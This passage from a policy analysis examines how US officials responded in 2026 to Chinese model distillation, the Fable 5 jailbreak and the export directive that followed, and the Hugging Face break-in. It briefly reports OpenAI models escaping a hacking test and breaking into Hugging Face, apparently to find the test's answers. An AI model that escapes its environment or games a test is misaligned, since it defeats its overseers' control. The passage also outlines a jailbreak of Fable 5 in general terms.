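Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, in the House on April 15, 2026. Lohn's testimony mistakenly attributed the bill to the Senate. The Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's page tracking the bill.

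The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as introduced, would give the State Department 180 days to determine which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks" and which had sold the attackers fraudulent accounts. The department would publish the attackers' names on a website. A committee of federal agencies would then vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, to which the Commerce Department added Huawei in 2019. The president could also choose to freeze a company's American assets.

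In that version, the mandatory vote on the Entity List covered only attacks after the first assessment. A company that stopped by then could avoid the vote, although the president could still punish it for earlier attacks. Lohn thought the bill might lack the "teeth" to live up to its title.

The title is also misleading because the bill's main provisions might not apply to a spy who broke into a data center and copied a model's weights. The bill mentions model weights in its opening statement, but its definition of an attack covers people who query a model to train another one, and the spy would not need to query anything. The provisions also would not have covered the breach at Mercor, a supplier of training data. Toner told the senators that hackers had taken four terabytes of data from Mercor about two weeks earlier.

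The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Washington to pass it. It could pass as part of the annual defense authorization act, as satellite controls did in 1998. Otherwise it will lapse with the current Congress in early January.

### From Kimi K3 to the Huawei comparison

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 brought the issue back into the news, as DeepSeek had. The Chinese model had downloadable weights and came close to the best American systems. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, reported that on July 21 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that had built their models on "theft." The next day, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese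 company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew.

Congress kept holding hearings but passed no laws as a result. The House Intelligence Committee's July hearing was about spies in AI laboratories, a danger much closer to weight theft.

In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest official accusation so far. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named in February. They called distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The agencies recommended, but did not require, that American developers watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers.

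*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. Meanwhile, Anthropic had independently stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which made it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

Members of Congress proposed gentler measures that autumn. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described a proposal for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation. Representative George Whitesides, a sponsor of that proposal, said each month without Chinese theft was "a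 month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs."

Whitesides's argument is a clear example of layering because it presents preventing theft as a way to gain time for safety. Hansen made a similar argument in a student journal but began with the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Although an American company had lost control of its own models, Hansen's proposed "first move" was a law against Chinese distillation. The time gained would help safety only if developers or Congress used it to work on safety.

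On November 20 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee report compared these models to Huawei's equipment, which Congress had warned about in 2012 and later paid to remove. The chairmen thought AI models would be harder to deal with, since a company can download one, adapt it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

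The comparison moved the debate away from theft. Only one of the report's five findings was mainly about the extraction of American capabilities, and the others covered adoption, cost, Chinese strategy and security risks. Its first group of recommendations was headed "Build the American Alternative," and another called for penalties for illicit extraction. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) that the chairmen wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The recommendations had no legal force.

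### What became binding

| Response | Tool | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| State bans on DeepSeek, early 2025 | Limits on government devices | Yes, for those devices |
| H.R. 8283, April 2026 | Public list, Entity List review, optional sanctions | No |
| NSTM-4, April 2026 | Information sharing and best practices | It directed federal policy but penalized no one |
| State Department messages, April 2026 | Diplomacy | No |
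| Bessent's threat, July 2026 | Financial sanctions | No sanctions had followed by mid-October |
| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, September 2026 | Security advice | No |
| Open-source and NIST bills, autumn 2026 | Industrial policy and voluntary standards | No |
| House chairmen's report, November 2026 | Recommendations | No |

The accusations grew more specific over the year, but the penalties remained hypothetical. In February companies accused three Chinese developers, and by September three federal agencies had accused six. In terms of securitization theory, officials made a securitizing move and a House committee accepted it unanimously, but no exceptional measures followed.

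| Indicator | What changed | Shift toward national security |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Officials threatened to use sanctions and the Entity List but had not done so by mid-October | Weak |
| Deciding agency | The NSA and FBI took a public role; the proposed standards would come from NIST, a civilian agency | Moderate |
| Secrecy | Officials withheld evidence against Moonshot, and the House report had a classified annex | Weak |
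| Money | The proposals would support American open models, but none had become law | Weak |
| Pending safety bills | None of the measures above would cancel a state safety law | None visible |

Illinois enacted its frontier AI law in July 2026, the same month that the White House accused Moonshot. This is some evidence against the idea that theft claims displace safety rules, but it is limited because the claims concerned distillation. Opponents of safety rules could not easily argue that an audit law had helped DeepSeek open false accounts.

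### Chips and the Trump–Xi summit

The US government tightened restrictions on AI chips only briefly after the DeepSeek episode, which suggests that alarm about China does not reliably lead to tighter controls. In April 2025 the government began to require licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but it reversed course in July. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue.

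The government also abandoned its first export control on model weights, which was the control most relevant to weight theft. In January 2025, just before R1 came out, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models and limited chip sales to many countries. In May, less than four months after the DeepSeek alarm, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

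The looser chip policy had little immediate effect. In April 2026 Lohn told the commission that, according to the commerce secretary, China had not bought any of the newly permitted chips. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese-made chips even if that caused shortages. Still, American officials had denounced Chinese copying and offered China better hardware within the same few months. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, so the goal of keeping America's lead can justify looser controls as well as tighter ones.

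Trade diplomacy may explain some of the restraint. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce when they met in October 2025, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended Entity List restrictions to listed companies' majority-owned subsidiaries. Another meeting was due in May 2026, and TechRadar expected the accusations against DeepSeek to raise tensions before it. The administration therefore had a reason to warn Beijing instead of imposing sanctions.

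The May summit cannot fully explain the delay. If officials had only wanted to protect the meeting, they could have acted in June, but they were still making threats in July and had listed no one by mid-October. Concern for the wider trade relationship or opposition at home could explain the longer delay. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price, and the House investigation found that many already did. The order of events does not show which of these factors mattered most.

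After a weight theft, a president in the middle of trade talks would face similar pressures. A formal protest and a few indictments might then be easier to agree on than sanctions against China's leading AI companies.

### Who benefits from the accusations

The companies that accuse Chinese developers of distillation also compete with them. Johnson reported that American AI companies had lobbied policymakers to make copying harder. Fedasiuk argued that an ecosystem limited to models nobody could distill would protect "two or three frontier labs" at everyone else's expense. Critics point out that these companies trained their own models on other people's writing and art, often without permission, and still face lawsuits over it.

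A company's commercial interest does not make its evidence false. The September advisory partly answered the objection about commercial interest, because it came from agencies with no product to sell. But the agencies did not publish most of their evidence, and some of the details they gave look wrong. They listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, although Anthropic did not release it until the end of September 2025. Their list for Moonshot included a small model that OpenAI lets anyone download and use. DeepSeek and Moonshot may well have distilled American models on a large scale, but these details are a reason to want a more careful public account.

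H.R. 8283 could help by requiring regular assessments of who had distilled which models. A supporter of sanctions wrote in Just Security that this was important because the debate had so far relied on disclosures from the companies whose models were targeted. However, the bill would not let the State Department publish a company's confidential information without that company's permission. Critics wanted Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for every name on the list, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a report from Taipei.

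### How much distillation helps

The benefit Chinese developers get from distillation is hard to measure. As CNAS explained, a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outside researchers have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing Chinese and American models doesn't isolate the effect of distillation either, because Chinese models' relatively strong results on science and coding tests could come from distillation or from a decision to concentrate on useful skills.

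CNAS based its case for action on indirect evidence. It argued that skilled companies in a competitive market would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if they ran such large campaigns without benefiting from them, and quoted a Chinese researcher who said China's AI companies needed to stop relying on shortcuts. It also cited an estimate that the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that models process. By comparison, DeepSeek had used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens in one stage of training R1.

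CNAS overstated the difference when it wrote that each of the three companies' shares would exceed this figure by "orders of magnitude." An equal split would have given each company between 50 billion and 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times the figure. The companies may not have taken equal shares, and they may not have used everything they collected.

Toner was more cautious than the intelligence agencies, telling the senators that distillation clearly helped Chinese developers but was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up with American ones. Fedasiuk likewise attributed R1's efficiency mostly to DeepSeek's own research. For policy, the size of the benefit matters less than whether a measure would reduce it without excessive drawbacks. Toner warned that rules aimed only at distillation could divert resources from more serious problems, such as detecting Chinese use of American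 models for cyberattacks.

The Entity List is weaker than it sounds. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025 because of its links to the Chinese military. According to the September advisory, the company had still distilled billions of tokens of data from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. CNAS explained that BIS does not treat answering a query over the internet as supplying a controlled item, so a listing may not stop an American company from serving a listed one. CNAS wanted Congress to close this gap and the president to declare a national emergency over distillation in the meantime.

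### Effects on researchers

Broad measures against theft could harm people who have stolen nothing. Distillation is a standard research method, and American companies use it on their own models. H.R. 8283 would exempt training that follows a model's terms of service, but this would let companies decide much of what counts as an attack. If a company tightened its terms, research that was legitimate a year earlier could become grounds for federal sanctions.

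The bill as introduced also covered any foreign person who carried out an extraction attack. A German academic who broke OpenAI's terms to train a small model could meet the definition. The penalties are optional, and the government would probably not sanction such a person, but a clear research exemption would be safer than relying on officials' judgment. CNAS proposed a narrower definition that covered only large-scale extraction for foreign adversaries.

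Chinese and Chinese American employees have less to fear from distillation rules than from a response to stolen weights. Distillers work from outside through ordinary accounts, so investigators have little reason to suspect a company's staff. If someone copied a weights file, investigators would immediately consider an insider, as they did when warhead secrets were lost at Los Alamos. Toner favored making it easier for companies to vet and monitor people with access to sensitive secrets, but asked for "a scalpel" and not "a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures." Lohn's proposal to admit more foreign researchers rested on the same view that American talent comes partly from abroad.

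Careful vetting fits that view only if companies apply it to everyone with the same access. If they mainly investigated people born in China, they could lose valuable researchers and still miss an insider from somewhere else.

### Why a weight theft would be different

Toner told the senators that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale, and Kratsios himself wrote in NSTM-4 that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original," as Asia Times reported. It would be easier to claim that the nation's survival is at stake if the original model were stolen than if it were distilled.

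Developers can also fight distillation themselves by closing accounts, checking customers' identities or changing how their models respond, and they can try again with each new model. None of these measures would recover stolen weights, so a company that had lost them would have more reason to ask the government for help. The timing would also differ, because distillation became public gradually, through disclosures from companies and agencies, and officials never had to respond to a single shocking announcement.

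For these reasons, a confirmed theft by a foreign intelligence service would probably bring a stronger response than distillation did, so the weak response in 2026 is poor evidence that policy would stay much the same. It does show that unanimous votes and harsh official language can coexist with months of inaction, even when the accused companies are Chinese.

AI companies readily publicized distillation because it made them look like victims of an unfair competitor, and the remedies they wanted fell mostly on foreigners. A weight theft would expose their own security failures and could lead Congress to regulate them. A developer may therefore be more likely to stay silent, as OpenAI did after its 2023 breach.

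A theft would also let opponents of disclosure argue that published safety information helps spies, an argument that distillation did not give them. Toner answered this argument in advance. She listed information that developers should share with the public, the government or auditors, including test results, the goals they train models to pursue, their reasons for thinking a model is safe, and how far they have automated their own research. A rival could learn little from it about how to build a model, and the most sensitive parts could go to the government through secure channels. The companies already store all of it on their own systems, where a spy who could steal the weights could probably read it anyway.

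## Observed responses to dangerous model behaviour in 2026

The distillation disputes had a foreign culprit but produced few binding measures. In the same months, officials also had to respond to alarms about what American models could do that involved no foreign thief. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. In June Amazon researchers got around the safeguards on a later version, and in July OpenAI's models broke into another company. These events serve as a comparison group. If policy also moved toward national security after them, a similar move after a weight theft might have happened without a foreign thief.

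### The June executive order

The Mythos announcement changed how the Trump administration talked about AI. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), officials had for months dismissed national security concerns about AI and mainly tried to override state safety laws. Then Anthropic reported that Mythos had found 6,202 serious flaws in open-source software within two months. In an effort led by chief of staff Susie Wiles, White House officials considered requiring government approval for new models, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

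By May they had settled on a voluntary plan. Trump was due to sign it as an executive order on May 21, but the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) says that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary reviews could become a licensing system, slow American developers and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

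The displacement prediction assumes that officials will use this argument against safety rules after a theft. In this case, the argument delayed a mild safety measure by 12 days even though no theft had occurred. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the order Trump signed on June 2 nearly identical to the leaked May draft. The main reported change cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30, which Sacks said would let companies take part without delaying their releases. Trump also faced pressure from supporters for more regulation. Days before the planned ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies asked him for mandatory tests.

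Much of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals with the government's own cyber defenses. For AI developers, it sets up classified tests of how well a model can hack, and a model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model." After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models qualify. Agencies share the results with developers "as appropriate," so a company might never learn how its model scored.

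A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," which the government helps to choose. Those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, could fix their systems before the public got the model. Sharing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses still cannot opt out of the NSA's designation (Breaking Defense, 2026). *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, an analysis by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for the law firm Skadden, warned that companies that stayed out might be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts.

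The order mainly added a secret threshold and let the NSA decide which models crossed it. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, thought it significant that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body, would make the final decision, but the change was smaller than that suggests. CAISI, which is civilian, already had testing agreements with developers, and NIST (2026) wrote in May that these supported tests in classified settings by evaluators from across the government.

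The rules for the voluntary review stayed secret too. The White House showed a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on August 4 but did not plan to publish it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the country could not regulate such an important technology through rules that were both secret and voluntary. Two days later, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered or which companies were trusted partners. Officials have a reasonable case for hiding the test questions, since developers could train their models to pass and attackers could learn what to try, but those reasons do not justify hiding the list of partners.

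The order reflected some concern about foreign theft. Its statement of policy includes protecting American intellectual property from "theft by adversaries," and Trump signed the order less than six weeks after the White House memo on distillation. But no section requires developers to secure their model weights, and the new tests measure what a model can do regardless of who uses it.

### An export control on a chatbot

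On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards against dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organizations for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way of wording requests that gets past its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on June 11, according to press reports collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026).

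The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a license. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic turned off both models for everyone within hours. The order was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

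Lutnick's order took the form of an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. Most export rules instead apply to every exporter, and each company works out whether its product and customers fall under them. The requirement in an "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to publish a proposed rule or invite comments. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications (S&P Global, 2026).

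The Commerce Department had often used these letters to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this letter unprecedented in breadth because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

The deemed-export rule helps explain why Anthropic shut the models down worldwide. The letter covered users abroad and foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. If it had covered only users abroad, Anthropic could have tried to block foreign connections and kept its American service running. To comply without a shutdown, the company would have had to know every user's nationality and residency status, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real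 time. Many businesses also build Anthropic's models into their own software, and a request from that software might come from a foreign employee.

### Two accounts of the danger

Sacks said the government had acted reluctantly. By his account, a trusted partner found the jailbreak, which could make a cyber weapon work, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks.

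Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem. According to the statement, the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account, though officials may have discussed the jailbreak without calling it a national security threat.

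Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tried, including one from China, could do the same. If these results are right, the directive did not take this ability away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The best argument for the government is that no other model on the market matched Mythos, so officials might reasonably have feared that someone would soon find a more serious jailbreak, even if this one had revealed little.

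There is some evidence that officials were also thinking about China. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The article did not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the subject with it. The suspicion was about access rather than stolen weights, and the government did not announce it.

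Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might obtain the models, but this is weak evidence of his motives. Export law gives BIS power over foreign access, so an official worried mainly about an American criminal would still have had to write about foreigners.

The administration had also clashed with Anthropic earlier in the year, when the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the directive, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Some observers thought Anthropic had brought this treatment on itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quoted the cybersecurity researcher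 Peter Girnus, who said a government will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition. In securitization theory's terms, Anthropic had helped make the securitizing move that the government then used against it.

### Was it legal?

The main legal doubt was whether using a model counts as receiving an export. The deemed-export rule applies only when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreign national. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on computers Anthropic controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and that it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

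The Commerce Department could answer that a foreign company might distill the model, which would make access almost as good as a release. The Harvard essay rejected this argument by comparing a model to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argued that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make access to a chatbot a controlled release.

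Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more willing to believe that the government had the authority. An answer from the model might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build hacking tools. That theory would cover only dangerous answers, but the letter also blocked harmless ones. Rozenshtein also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law already covered such access.

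The letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but it also applied to people with no connection to military intelligence or those countries, such as a nurse in London. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, questioned this in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They also asked whether the department had skipped the interagency review and public notice that Congress requires before it controls an emerging technology. On June 23, the company Legion Legaltech sued, arguing among other things that the law protects the model and its output as "informational materials."

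Most of these doubts would be weaker if the government were trying to protect model weights. Rozenshtein called weights the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. BIS could send every leading developer a letter barring foreign employees from accessing the weights file, and it would have a better case in court than it did over Fable 5. Such a letter would not affect ordinary users, but it might exclude researchers a developer needed to fix its security.

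### How the shutdown ended

Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also rejected more harmless programming requests. On June 26 Lutnick allowed organizations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the right to change the list at any time. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

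In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to the German broadcaster DW. The company also promised officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff and computing power to help test them. A safety law could have contained the same terms, but one company had negotiated these privately under an export order. Spencer Fane, another law firm, wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the terms needed careful scrutiny, and Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

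The directive also made the June order less voluntary in practice. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler what would happen if the next developer did not come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they ignored the order's process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had concluded in June that developers needed government permission to release a frontier model. This overstated the law, but other companies had reason to act as if it were true. OpenAI, which had called the reviews of its model unsustainable, worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on July 9. Google gave officials early access to a new cybersecurity model the same month.

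Lutnick sent a private letter, and at first the only audience whose cooperation he needed was Anthropic. Congress started asking questions after the models were offline. The Copenhagen School would expect a public claim that the country's survival was at stake, followed by an audience's acceptance. The episode fits Basaran's point about ordinary laws with exceptional effects. The Fable controls also ended far sooner than the satellite controls of 1999, which Congress had written into a statute. One official had imposed the Fable controls and could remove them 18 days later without a vote.

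The shutdown, an American measure meant to stop misuse, led to demands abroad for industrial policy. Nolan quoted Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, who compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, responded to the shutdown by criticizing Britain for putting AI safety ahead of building competitive systems.

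### After the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI switched off its models' usual safety filters for a hacking test. During the test, the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16.

California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because it expressly excludes this kind of safety test, according to KQED. OpenAI published an account anyway and said it had been in contact with law enforcement. The new federal framework would not have applied either, because it covers the weeks before a developer shares a model with outside partners, and these models escaped during an internal test. The closest provision in the June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI agents to break into computers, but OpenAI had not told its models to attack anyone.

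Hamza Chaudhry predicted an indictment or sanctions after KQED described this same intrusion with a foreign state as the culprit. Prosecutors and diplomats have well-practiced responses to a foreign intelligence service, but they had none for an American company that had lost control of its own software. If the public wants action in such a case, legislators have to write a new rule. That takes longer, but the rule is more likely to be about safety.

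The investigation also complicated the debate about Chinese models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company's staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading models from commercial providers, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights from Z.AI, one of the Chinese companies on the Entity List. A ban on Chinese models would have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate an American accident.

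On July 23, a week after the disclosure, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Its main provisions predate the incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an article on the forum LessWrong, traced them to the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that appeared seven weeks earlier, also before the Fable directive. The sponsors had a proposal ready when a suitable event occurred, as Kingdon's model predicts.

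The June draft would have imposed a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explained. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet for frontier AI but judged that the ban made it do more harm than good. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised FRONTIER Act, as of December, would leave stronger state laws in place and set no binding federal safety standards.

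Hashim and colleagues described two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval to release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

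The link between these two proposals and the Hugging Face incident is inferred from their provisions. The SAFE AI Act fits the incident best, since its liability rule could have given Hugging Face a claim against OpenAI, and evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed that the test environment was insecure. The MONITOR Act fits less well, because requiring approval before release would not by itself prevent an escape during testing. Its approval rule looks more like a response to the Fable dispute, in which the government blocked a model without a process designed by Congress. These similarities do not prove that either event inspired a bill, and legislators had been discussing licenses for advanced AI since 2023.

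### Comparison with the theft claims

| Type of response | Claims of foreign theft | Hacking ability and the Fable 5 jailbreak | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding restriction | State bans on DeepSeek's app on government devices | A license requirement that led to an 18-day worldwide shutdown | None known |
| Threatened penalty | Sanctions and the Entity List | New export controls on developers that skip the voluntary review | None known |
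| Safety testing | None | Voluntary federal review; Anthropic's testing commitments | Proposed audits and evaluators |
| Secrecy | Officials withheld much of their evidence | Classified tests, an unpublished framework and a private letter | Both companies published accounts |
| Proposals in Congress | A bill against distillation and several milder ones | The Great American AI Act draft | The FRONTIER Act, drafted earlier; possibly the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals |
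| Main target | Chinese developers | Anthropic | American developers |

The federal government's most drastic action in the table was against a leading American developer, which BIS forced to withdraw its best models over a flaw in the company's safeguards. Meanwhile, by July, BIS had gone nine months without adding anyone to the Entity List, its longest pause since 2008, according to figures that S&P Global cited. It was also asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

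These responses do not establish that officials care more about dangerous models than about foreign theft. The binding restriction on Anthropic was a single letter to a company already in conflict with the administration, and another developer might have received a phone call instead. The theft claims concerned distillation, which takes place over months, while officials believed that anyone could use the Fable jailbreak immediately. They might consider a theft of weights as urgent as the jailbreak.

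The events also overlapped too much to treat the columns as separate experiments. Mythos and the White House memo on distillation both came out in April. In the eight days from July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies with sanctions, the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill. A member of Congress who supported that bill could have been responding to any of the other events.

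The same few officials also shaped several of the responses. Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign the May order, told Amodei in June that he was making a bad decision, and made the sanctions threat in July. Sacks opposed a 90-day voluntary review in May because it might slow American companies, then defended an order in June that stopped one of them completely. A different administration might have reacted differently to the same events, but there is no way to check this from what happened in 2026.

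If the government shut down a leading model with an "is informed" letter in the first weeks after a weight theft, this would no longer look like an extraordinary reaction to foreign spying. The government already did this in the Fable case in June 2026, without a publicized theft. Letters restricting access to weights at every major developer would be better evidence that the theft had changed policy, because Lutnick's letter applied to two models from one company.

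## Who would gain and who would lose influence

An order restricting access to model weights at every major developer would give BIS power over decisions that AI companies now make themselves. Other responses would shift money, access to secrets, or standing as experts between groups. Until a theft happens, the best evidence of who would benefit is how these resources moved in 2025 and 2026, and what happened to similar groups after earlier scandals.

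### The intelligence agencies

The intelligence agencies would start with an advantage because they would hold most of the evidence. Congress, companies and reporters would depend on what the NSA and FBI chose to disclose about the thief.

These agencies were already gaining influence over AI. The June order let the NSA decide which models needed special review. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "we want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the White House's SI Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), so an intelligence chief would already be coordinating federal AI policy if someone stole a model.

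The change may be smaller than Clayton's title implies, since he spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer and once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. His task force includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

The agencies could also lose standing, because a theft would be partly their failure. Congress would ask why they had not detected it, especially after former officials warned in July about weak counterintelligence at AI companies. After the nuclear disclosures of 1999, Congress reorganized the Energy Department, which had failed to protect the secrets.

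Security officials do not always want the same thing, either. Axios reported in April that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the June export dispute. An agency that relies on a company's models has a reason to oppose penalties that would shut those models down.

In Congress, the intelligence committees would probably hear the classified evidence first. Their members could then tell colleagues how serious the theft was, while members who write AI legislation on other committees might know much less. But members who heard the same evidence might still disagree, as they did after the TikTok briefings.

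### BIS and the states

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the clearest legal route to more power, since it can already restrict exports of a company's technology by sending the company a private letter. A theft would also help its case for a larger enforcement budget. But after the 1998 disclosures about satellite exports, Congress took that licensing away from Commerce because many members thought the department was too friendly to exporters. Critics could make the same complaint about BIS, which has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China.

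The Commerce Department had legal authority in the Fable dispute but not full control of it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributed the decision to a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the order, appears to have had less influence than some of them.

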